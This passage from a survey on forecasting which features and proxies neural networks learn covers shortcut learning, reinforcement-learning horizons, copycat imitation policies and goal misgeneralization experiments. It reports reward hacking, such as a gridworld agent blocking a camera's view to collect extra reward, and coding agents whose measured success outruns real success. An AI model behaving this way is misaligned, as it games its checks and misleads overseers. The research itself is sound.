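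A two-layer ReLU network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product a · μ, according to an approximate rule derived from the neural tangent kernel. Here a is the amplification of the feature's signal, and μ increases with the feature's predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04, so the network should rely more on the less predictive feature if its signal is amplified more than about 1.24 times as much. The derivation assumes that examples of each class are tightly clustered.

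In images, a larger object is more available. When a circle and a square both predicted the label, a convolutional network favoured the larger one, even when it was less reliable. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than the optimal classifier would, and Hermann and colleagues inferred that backgrounds are more available than birds. By itself, this inference is circular, because it uses the networks' behaviour to establish the property meant to explain that behaviour. But when they also shrank the background or removed its colour, the networks classified more of the images with conflicting birds and backgrounds by the bird, as expected.

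### Spanish code and English prose

In a 2026 experiment, researchers looked for a single number that would predict which feature a language model adopts. If all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, a classifier meant to distinguish code from prose could learn to distinguish Spanish from English instead. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on such data, it classified text by language and put Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code.

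The researchers ran similar contests for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text, such as tone, the use of capitals and whether the text contained lies. They gave each feature a *strength*, which works like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts which feature will win and by how much. When they predicted the winner of each pair using strengths calculated from the other pairs, they were right for 92% of pairs. A simpler method based on the words in the texts was right for about 67%.

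Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest features. For example, when all the true texts in training were emotional and all the false ones were flat, the classifier learned the emotional tone, so a lie detector trained on such data would detect tone instead of lies. Feature strengths were similar in other language models, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.92.

A single strength per feature does not always predict which feature the model learns. The model learned mood when confident texts were happy and hesitant ones sad, but confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. When two features had nearly equal strengths, about 40% of the training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every input. AI agents carried out most of the work, and the researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, although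 they were fairly confident in the overall result. The method is at level 5 because the strengths come from training the same model on other pairs of features.

### Simple in which language?

The main objection to forecasts based on simplicity is that a feature's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. Changing the programming language changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for objects with very long descriptions, but if two features both have short descriptions, it can reverse which one is simpler.

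Yang and colleagues, who define a shortcut by rule length, treat "complexity measure" and "description language" as the same thing. Their definition covers measures as different as parameter count and weight size. In any such language, at most 2ᵏ rules can be described in k bits or fewer, so most rules must have long descriptions, but the language determines which ones.

The choice of input encoding can greatly change a feature's degree, as parity shows. Suppose we replace each bit in a string x₁, x₂, …, written as +1 and −1, with the product of all the bits so far, so that y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁x₂, and so on. No information is lost, but the parity of the first ten bits, which had degree 10, is now the single symbol y₁₀ and has degree 1. The original fifth bit, which had degree 1, is now the product y₄y₅ and has degree 2. The architecture can also affect how simple a feature is, since parity is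 simple for an automaton but outside C-RASP.

Murali and colleagues give an example in which a spurious feature always appears in the first position of the input. An ordinary network can use this feature as a shortcut, but a network that treats its input as an unordered set may be unable to, because it cannot distinguish the first value from the others.

Researchers who define difficulty in advance can reply that they have already chosen a language suited to the learner. Qiu and colleagues use degree because theory links it to the time that gradient-based training takes on the original bits. The neural tangent kernel is suited even more closely to the learner because it is calculated from the architecture. This reply works, but it moves the forecast from level 1 to level 3. Scimeca and colleagues could also point out that three very different architectures relied most on the same cue. That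 is evidence of a bias shared by image networks, but it may not extend to other networks. GRUs and LSTMs tended to learn different rules for forming English questions.

Researchers who measure difficulty on a model can reply that the learner is the right description language. Marty and colleagues say that the length of a rule depends on the learning algorithm, which may already contain knowledge about the task. Pretraining can therefore make a complicated core feature easy to learn.

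The explanation becomes circular if a feature is called easy simply because the network chose it. Lovering et al. and Marty et al. avoid this by measuring each feature on its own before predicting what happens when two compete. To do this, someone must have the model, know both features, and train on each of them first. Different measurements can also disagree. In the experiment on text features, strengths from fine-tuning had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with strengths from a linear classifier trained on the same model's activations.

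### Agreements and conflicts

The formulas for parities and the measurements on language models both show that networks can rely on an easier feature over a more reliable one, and that this tendency is harder to overcome when the difference in difficulty is bigger. The agreement is useful because the two approaches have little in common.

Hermann and colleagues varied the strength of a feature's signal and proved that a linear network has no bias towards more available features, while Lim and colleagues varied the number of examples and found that a linear network favours features of the majority clusters. These seemingly conflicting results also rest on different assumptions about variation within each class. The proof by Hermann and colleagues assumes very little variation, and without variation the effect of cluster size on the final weights also disappears from the formula of Lim and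 colleagues. A forecaster would therefore have to know how much real examples vary within a class.

Researchers also disagree about whether shortcuts last. Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core feature even when only 1% of examples contradicted the spurious one, but those networks had an unlimited supply of new examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the shortcut survives if contradictory examples are rare enough and training stops at a certain point. Neither result shows what happens in ordinary training, where the network sees the same finite set of examples repeatedly.

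It is also unclear whether the share or the number of contradictory examples matters more. Lovering and colleagues varied the share, but the number rose with it. In the experiment on text features, the number was what mattered. The formula of Marty and colleagues also suggests this, because the total penalty for an imperfect rule depends mainly on how many exceptions the learner has to encode. If the number does matter more, collecting more data of the same kind can weaken a simple shortcut even though the correlation stays the same.

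### From planted features to natural data

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the proxy because they had planted or chosen it. Predicting which of two named features a network will use is much easier than predicting which of the many properties of a natural dataset it will use. The methods do not identify possible shortcuts, but they could help a developer who already has a list of them by ranking them before training.

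Planted features may also be unusually easy to forecast. Qiu and colleagues found that popular benchmarks have spurious features that are much simpler than their core features. A method that performs well on such benchmarks may do worse when the spurious and core features are close in difficulty. Natural features also overlap, and several may each predict part of the label. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may then blend features instead of switching from one to another, a case their theory does not cover. The ranking of text features also became less reliable with six correlated features instead of two.

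Scimeca and colleagues' experiment with face photographs is a partial test of what happens with natural images. They chose ethnicity, gender and age as the possible cues and selected photographs so that each cue predicted the label perfectly. The networks reached 100% accuracy on new photographs selected in the same way, but none of the three cues fully accounted for this accuracy. The researchers suspected that the networks were also using an unlabelled cue.

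## Planning horizon, credit assignment and memory in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect the situations it meets next, unlike a network's answers in most of the tasks so far. The reward for an action may come many steps later, so a forecaster can also ask how far apart in time the relevant events are.

### Three lengths of time

Researchers usually describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible policy. In a *partially observable* process, the agent's observations leave out part of the state, as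 when a parked van hides a pedestrian from a driver. The agent may need to remember earlier observations.

When researchers call a task "long-horizon", they may mean any of three properties:

- The *planning horizon* is how many steps or sub-goals ahead an agent must look to choose well now.
- The credit-assignment horizon is the delay between an action and its reward, which Ni and colleagues measure as the smallest number of steps after which the best action has earned more in total than any other action would have.
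- The *memory length* is how many recent observations the agent needs to act as well as it would with the whole history.

Memory length is also different from memory demand. An agent in the Passive T-Maze has to remember only one bit, but for the whole episode.

### Deep goals require a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent can't do well on long sequences of goals without learning how its environment behaves. Their agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

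A *world model* here means an estimate P̂ of the transition function. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, that the number of states is finite, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities stay fixed. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines a world model whose error for each transition is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

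If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one on goals of depth 101, the error in its model of a transition with probability 0.5 is at most 0.1. At depth 401, the error is at most 0.05. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

In the proof, a tester estimates how often action a in state s leads to s′ by offering the agent bets. The tester sets the goal of trying this transition ten times and getting either at most k successes or more than k, and the agent must commit to one alternative with its first action. As the tester raises k, a good agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near the typical number of successes. If the true probability is 0.7, an optimal agent switches at k = 7, and the estimate is (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts,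 it switches at 70, and the estimate is 0.695. Deeper goals allow more attempts and so give a finer estimate.

The bound is useless for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better. An optimal policy for a *myopic* agent, whose goals must come true immediately after its first action, places no limits on any transition probability. If all the actions available in a state had the same effects, every policy would be optimal for immediate goals, whatever those effects were, so no policy can rule out any probability between 0 and 1. When actions have different effects, a myopic agent must know which one is best for each goal, but not how likely it is to work.

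One experiment tested a simplified version of the betting method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, yet the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as agents mastered deeper goals. However, these agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit model they had learned, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model but doesn't test whether deep goals would make a network without a model develop one.

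### Room for a shortcut

The theorem helps a forecaster rule out candidate shortcuts. A rule that ignores how the environment works can't have a low failure rate on a wide range of deep goals. It will therefore lose reward if training requires a low failure rate across such a range, but it may lose none on a task with a short horizon.

The theorem for myopic agents shows only that an agent can be optimal without a world model, not that short-horizon tasks produce shortcuts. A network may learn the dynamics anyway, for instance because its architecture or pretraining makes them easy to learn. Whether it does depends on the learner, and these theorems deliberately assume nothing about the learner. They are level 1 results, and they don't predict that training will reach a low failure rate.

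A long task also doesn't exclude every shortcut. The proof requires the agent to succeed at many different goals, not just a long one. In a deterministic game with a thousand moves, a fixed starting position and a single goal, an agent could play perfectly by memorizing a thousand moves. The bound can also be too loose for rare events. For the agent with goals of depth 101, it allows an error of about 0.02 on a transition with probability 0.01, which is twice the probability.

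A world model may also not be enough for an agent to handle a change in its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that the transition function is enough for an agent to pursue new goals in the same environment, but it doesn't show which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. If a lamp and an alarm always come on together, an agent can predict both without knowing whether the lamp triggers the alarm, so it has no basis for predicting whether the alarm will still come on if someone removes the lamp. An agent can also know its environment perfectly and still pursue an unintended goal, as in goal misgeneralization.

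### The effective horizon

An environment with A actions and T steps has A^T possible sequences of actions, and in the worst case an algorithm has to try about half of them to find the best. Training usually needs far fewer. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tried to explain when training succeeds.

Their measure comes from a simple search procedure for deterministic environments. At each step, the procedure tries every sequence of the next k actions. It follows each sequence with random actions until the end of the episode, does this m times, and averages the total reward. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. The whole search takes T²Aᵏm steps, which equals T²A^H if

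H = k + log_A m

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H with which this procedure finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

For example, suppose an episode has ten steps with two actions at each, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences is correct. If the agent earns a point for each right action until its first mistake, a single random continuation is enough to judge an action, because the right action always earns at least one point and the wrong one earns none. So k = 1 and m = 1, which gives H = 1 + log₂ 1 = 1. If the agent instead receives all its points at the end of the episode, the totals are the same, and so is H. But if the agent is rewarded only for completing the correct sequence, a random continuation of the right first action succeeds once in 512 tries, and the procedure needs hundreds of continuations.

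| When the environment pays | Credit-assignment horizon | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| After each right action | 1 | 1 |
| The same points, at the end | 10 | 1 |
| One point at the end, for a perfect sequence | 10 | Close to 10 |

A task therefore becomes hard for this kind of search when random play after a good action rarely earns more than random play after a bad one, and delay alone does not make it hard.

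To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid gridworlds. They used a program to list every state, transition and reward in each environment, which in some cases had tens of millions of states. In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent would play optimally if it always chose the action that would earn the highest average reward if all later actions were random.

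They then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on each environment. The table compares predictions from the effective horizon with those from the full horizon T and from an older measure, the *effective planning window*, which ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. The correlations are rank correlations between the predictions and the amount of training the algorithm needed, on the environments it solved. Accuracy is the share of environments for which the prediction of success or failure was right.

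| Prediction based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full horizon (worst case) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |

The effective horizon predicted how much training PPO or DQN needed about as well as the other algorithm's results did, but its estimates were typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO, which solved 95 of the environments, and 75% for DQN, which solved 117. The researchers also chose the cut-off between success and failure that best fitted these same results. The measure was less reliable for predicting how extra intermediate rewards would change the training time. On 77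 such variants, its correlation with the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.70 for the planning window on DQN.

These are level 3 forecasts because they rely on the dynamics, the rewards and the fact that both algorithms explore largely at random. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the effective horizon requires the full table of the environment, which nobody has for most realistic tasks. They also acknowledge that it doesn't capture generalization, an agent's ability to reuse in one state what it learned in similar ones.

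That second limit matters most for shortcuts. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, an agent can succeed by memorizing one sequence of actions, which would fail if the level changed. We can therefore correctly forecast that an agent will succeed without knowing whether it will learn the intended solution or memorize such a sequence.

A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), partly closes the gap. It makes the BRIDGE environments random by adding a 25% chance that the previous action repeats, so a memorized sequence of actions no longer works. It also replaces the search procedure's averages with neural networks that estimate the value of actions from random play. The new procedure found an optimal policy in 85% of the cases where PPO and DQN both did, and in none where both failed. But the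 theory assumes only that the networks generalize to new data from the same distribution, and networks that rely on shortcuts do that too.

### Mazes that separate memory from credit assignment

Ni and colleagues built two almost identical mazes to find out which kind of long delay transformers can handle. In both, the agent walks down a corridor to a junction and must turn towards one of two goals. A sign shows which goal is correct, and small penalties keep the agent moving towards the junction. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at the sign. In the Active T-Maze, the sign is one step behind the agent, so it should first step back to read it. That step benefits the agent only at the end of the episode.

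Transformers solved the passive version at every length up to 1,500 steps. LSTMs began to fail at 250, where they did worse than a memoryless agent that walks to the junction and guesses. In the active version, both networks failed at 250 steps. The transformers had enough memory for this length, and they reached the junction, so the obstacle must have been assigning credit to the first step. A pixel-based task in which the agent must pick up a key long before reaching a door gave similar results. Adding layers helped at delays of around 100 steps but not at 250.

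The example with points held back until the end showed that a delay can be harmless. A likely reason it matters here is that an agent that moves at random gains nothing from having read the sign. Stepping back to read it becomes valuable only once the agent knows how to use the information, so random exploration won't reveal its value.

Transformers remember better than LSTMs in the maze, but they make occasional errors on the flip-flop, which LSTMs master. In the maze the relevant observation is always the first one, whereas in the flip-flop the network has to find the latest of many writes. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the agent must retrieve past information as well as how far back that information is.

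An agent that guesses at the junction in the Active T-Maze earns about half the available reward, so engineers can see during training that something is wrong. This makes the failure less worrying than a shortcut, which by definition does well in training. On this evidence, a long credit-assignment horizon is a stronger reason to predict that an agent will fail to learn the task than to predict that it will learn a shortcut.

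Ni and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the memory an optimal policy needs, which a forecaster can work out from the task alone. The policy never needs to look further back than the earliest events that the current rewards and transitions depend on, and it may need much less. In a task called Repeat First, the agent must keep naming the first symbol it saw, up to 831 steps later, but it can do this correctly by remembering only its previous action and repeating it.

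### Copycat policies

In *imitation learning*, a network learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of rewards. In the simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, it learns to predict the expert's action from the current observation. Copying the last action can then become a shortcut.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light. On the road, where the network itself is in control, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network that never saw the dashboard would have had to learn to watch the road.

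They reproduced this in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In Pong, for instance, a small number in the corner of the screen showed that action. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action made better predictions than the one that didn't, but played worse. The researchers cite the same pattern in a realistic driving simulator, where Wang and colleagues had given one network the car's recent path. That network scored better on held-out demonstrations but had about twice as many collisions.

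Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* and proposed two conditions for it. The expert's actions must be strongly correlated over time, and the network must be able to infer past actions from its observations. For example, if a driver waits at a red light for 100 frames and then drives for another 100, the rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only once, when the light turns green. Two successive frames are enough to tell whether the car was moving.

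A forecaster can check both conditions in the demonstrations before training. This makes the copycat problem one of the few cases where a level 2 forecast specifies the proxy, which is the previous action. The conditions don't determine how strongly a network will rely on that action, and researchers had seen such failures before Wen and colleagues proposed the conditions.

Wen and colleagues used six simulated robots whose sensors reported positions but not speeds. Networks that saw the last two observations acted more repetitively than the expert in every case. When the researchers predicted each action from the previous nine, the average squared error was about 3 to 38 times smaller for the networks than for the expert. One walking robot fell because it kept its right knee extended, and some copies of a running robot never started to move. Networks that were more repetitive relative to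 their expert tended to perform worse, but this comparison covers only six tasks and requires trained networks.

Wen and colleagues ran a better test by removing the proxy. They trained networks to discard information about the previous action unless it helped to identify the next one, and limited how much other information could pass through. The walking robot's reward rose from 592 to 1,296 (the expert's was 2,428), and the hopping robot's rose from 293 to 1,086.

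Adding history can still improve performance. Without any correction, networks with two observations outperformed those with one on five of the six robots, because they could infer the missing speeds. The running robot's average reward rose from −38 to 820, despite the copies that never moved. So a forecaster who correctly predicts the copycat shortcut may still be wrong to predict that a network will do better without its history, because that depends on how much the current observation leaves out.

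The format of the inputs can also change which rule a network learns. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) treat copycat policies as a form of shortcut learning, and describe self-driving cars that never move again once they have stopped. Their remedy is to give the network a rough guess at the right action, calculated from only the latest frame, as an extra input. They explain the effect with a small experiment in which a network learned the function 1.5x⁵ + 2x from values of x between 0 and 1. In that range, the function is nearly equal to 1.5x⁴ + 2x. When the network also received x⁴ as an input, it followed the wrong function between 1 and 2, and when it received x⁵ instead, it followed the right one, although neither input added any information beyond x.

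*GABRIL* (2025) still describes this kind of confusion as common, and uses records of human demonstrators' gaze to guide the network's attention.

### Does the horizon change the proxy?

No published experiment appears to vary only a task's horizon and measure which proxy an agent learns, so the claim that short horizons encourage shortcuts has no direct test.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) reports the closest experiment. Agents moved around a grid with five apples, five monsters and five shields. They received a reward of +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. A shield gave no reward itself but destroyed one monster. Each agent trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and was then tested on episodes of 200 steps. The agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than the others, and kept collecting shields after the monsters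 were gone. Those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

Shah and colleagues explain the agents' preference for shields by the states the agents met in training. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes had little chance to learn what to do without them. Episode length changed the training distribution as well as the horizon, so the short horizon may not have caused the preference. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the episodes at 25 steps and starting some of them without monsters. If the preference disappeared, the horizon itself would not be the cause.

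Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, held the task fixed and varied how many steps of future reward training took into account. In their gridworld, an agent is meant to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the block go in. An agent that first covers the camera's view with one block can push both into the hole and collect two rewards. Agents that optimized over longer horizons were more likely to do this. Agents that optimized one step at a time, guided by an estimate of how useful each action would be, pushed in a single block as intended. But when that estimate was noisy, the agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well.

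This result contradicts the idea that short horizons lead to shortcuts, but it concerns reward hacking, where the reward itself is flawed. A longer horizon lets an agent find plans that exploit the flaw over several steps. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar trend in coding agents as they take more steps at run time. The gap between their success on the measured task and on the real one grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Unlike the gridworld experiment, this study did not vary the training horizon.

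The result of Richens and colleagues is compatible with these findings. An agent that succeeds at many deep goals must know its environment well, and it needs that knowledge to exploit a flawed reward. The mazes of Ni and colleagues would be well suited to testing whether the horizon affects reliance on proxies when the reward is correct. Researchers could paint the wall at the junction in a colour that usually matches the right goal, then lengthen the corridor or move the sign, and record how often the agent follows the colour when it indicates the wrong goal.

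## Demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and an attempt to predict it

The agents that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone showed *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward is correct throughout training.

### A wrong goal or a lost skill

An agent can also do badly in new conditions because its skills no longer work. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished this failure from goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. The agent was either pursuing some goal or following a fixed rule that reacts only to its immediate surroundings. If the path is more probable under the goal explanation and the agent still earns little reward, it has misgeneralized its goal.

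They checked this definition on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. One path led efficiently to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had since moved. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that this path was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after the starting point changed.

Shah and colleagues add that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They test this by asking whether a little further tuning would be enough for it to do so. If not, the failure is one of capability.

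### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right beside a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

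The agent still picked up many coins because they lay in its way. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible barely changed the reward. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more often when it was placed at random in 2% of the training levels, and more often still when that share was higher. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it then found coins anywhere in the level.

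In the next demonstration, it took more variation in training to remove the shortcut. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and widened the region step by step. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner had long stopped being a reliable guide.

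In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The researchers then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour.

In the last of their demonstrations, no proxy matches the reward perfectly. An agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

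### A bad guide and a felled forest

One of Shah and colleagues' cases came from an existing agent that nobody had designed to fail. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

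The researchers then paired the agent with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed this bot too, and did far worse than it would have by moving randomly. Its inputs included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability.

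In another case, an agent earns a point for each tree it cuts down on a small grid. When n of the 10 possible trees are standing, a new one appears at each step with probability

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 · log(1 + n) / log 11)

With five trees standing, a new one takes between four and five steps to grow on average. With one tree it takes about 12, and with none about a million. The best policy therefore leaves some trees standing. The agent learned continuously, without separate training and test phases. As it got better at cutting, it usually felled every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, it never recovered.

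### Reading the proxies from the task

Someone who had studied these tasks before training might have noticed the following regularities.

| Task | Regularity in the rules or training levels | What the agent pursued |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the far right, beside a wall | The right-hand side |
| Maze with fixed cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The corner |
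| Maze with yellow line | The target is always both yellow and a line | Usually yellow |
| Keys and chests | Each chest needs a key, and keys are scarce | Keys |
| Spheres | Every partner knows the right order | The partner's path |
| Trees | A beginner always gains by cutting faster | Cutting as fast as possible |

The keys are the clearest case. The number of chests an agent can open is the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests. Training had fewer keys than chests, so collecting every key was part of the best policy, but the test had fewer chests than keys. For CoinRun, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, had already stated the regularity that the agent starts on the far left and the coin is on the far right.

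But this table was made after the fact. Once we know that the agent ran right, it is easy to notice that the coin was always on the right. Before training, the same facts would also have suggested "reach the wall", and CoinRun shows how hard it is to choose between such candidates. The training algorithm uses an *actor*, which picks the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. So the actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

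Researchers made some informal predictions. Before Langosco and colleagues built either task, Matthew Barnett had proposed the change from scarce to plentiful keys, and Evan Hubinger had proposed the maze with the fixed cheese. Langosco and colleagues also expected a proxy to correlate with the reward in training and to be easier to learn, either because its features are simpler or because it yields reward more often. These criteria don't rank the candidate proxies, and the tasks were chosen to produce failures. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence about how common goal misgeneralization is, and that their account does not predict which goal an agent will learn.

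Agents' behaviour in the maze with the yellow line is the hardest to predict from the task, because colour and shape identified the target equally well. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version. They concluded that the agents detected the target through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random seed and retraining could reverse an agent's preference.

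### Levels that separate the goal from the proxy

A forecaster who can't name the proxy may still be able to predict when training will allow a model to learn one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) classifies levels by whether they penalize a given proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible performance on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C.

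Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and the total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy on every level loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the best possible average reward by some amount ε, and if ε is at least α, the proxy-following agent counts as good enough. In deployment, where a larger share β of levels are distinguishing, the agent can lose more than βC.

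For example, with α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment. If training stops within 0.02 of the best average, it may well produce such an agent.

This theorem shows only that the failure is possible, because it makes no assumption about which policies the learner prefers. It also doesn't give a value for ε, which nobody knows before training. A forecaster can tell from the training distribution that rare exceptions are risky, but not how rare an exception has to be before it becomes a risk.

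### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training objective based on the agent's regret, measured separately on each level θ:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy and V is its expected total reward. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret, over all distributions of levels, is as small as possible. In practice, a second algorithm, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent to train on. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary supplies mazes with the cheese far from the corner, even if such mazes were rare at first.

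The proof is short. An agent that can see the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible value of the largest regret is zero. An agent whose largest regret is within ε of zero therefore has a regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution. If part of the level is hidden, even the best policy has some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

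The adversary has to look for the highest regret rather than the lowest reward because some mazes have no route to the cheese. Every agent earns zero reward in these mazes and learns nothing from them, but their regret is also zero because no agent could have done better. When the adversary looked for the lowest reward in experiments, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of its store of levels in most settings.

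They tested the idea in three gridworlds, one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy unless levels that distinguished it from the goal made up about 10% of the total in the corner and keys tasks, or 1% in the dish task. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to help greatly, so a threshold found in one task is a poor forecast of the threshold in another.

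The regret-based methods worked with rarer distinguishing levels. In the corner task, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method, which also edits levels and knows the best achievable reward exactly, was robust in all three tasks at every share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. On keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best achievable reward from past attempts. High scores are hard to reach by luck when chests are scarce, so the adversary was relying on inaccurate estimates.

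Extending ordinary training past 200 million steps gradually eliminated goal misgeneralization in the dish agents when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough for them to match most regret-based methods. The improvement fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce ε.

The input format also affected how often agents pursued the dish. The agent observes the maze through several channels, and in the main experiments six showed the dish and only one showed the cheese. With one channel each, even ordinary training was fairly robust. Adding channels for the dish made agents much more likely to pursue it, the same availability effect that Hermann and colleagues found in image classifiers. A forecaster could have seen this asymmetry in the input format before training.

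Training with minimax regret does not require specifying the proxy goal in advance, but the adversary must be able to reach levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and the reward must be reliable in those levels. When the adversary could neither draw nor create such levels, the agents still pursued the proxy.

### Preferences in 276 mazes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) is a direct attempt to predict which goal an agent will pursue. Brown and Young trained agents to reach a coloured shape in small random mazes. Each goal had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), giving 12 possible objects. Some agents trained in one stage, and others had a second stage with a different goal. A sequence of stages is a *training pipeline*.

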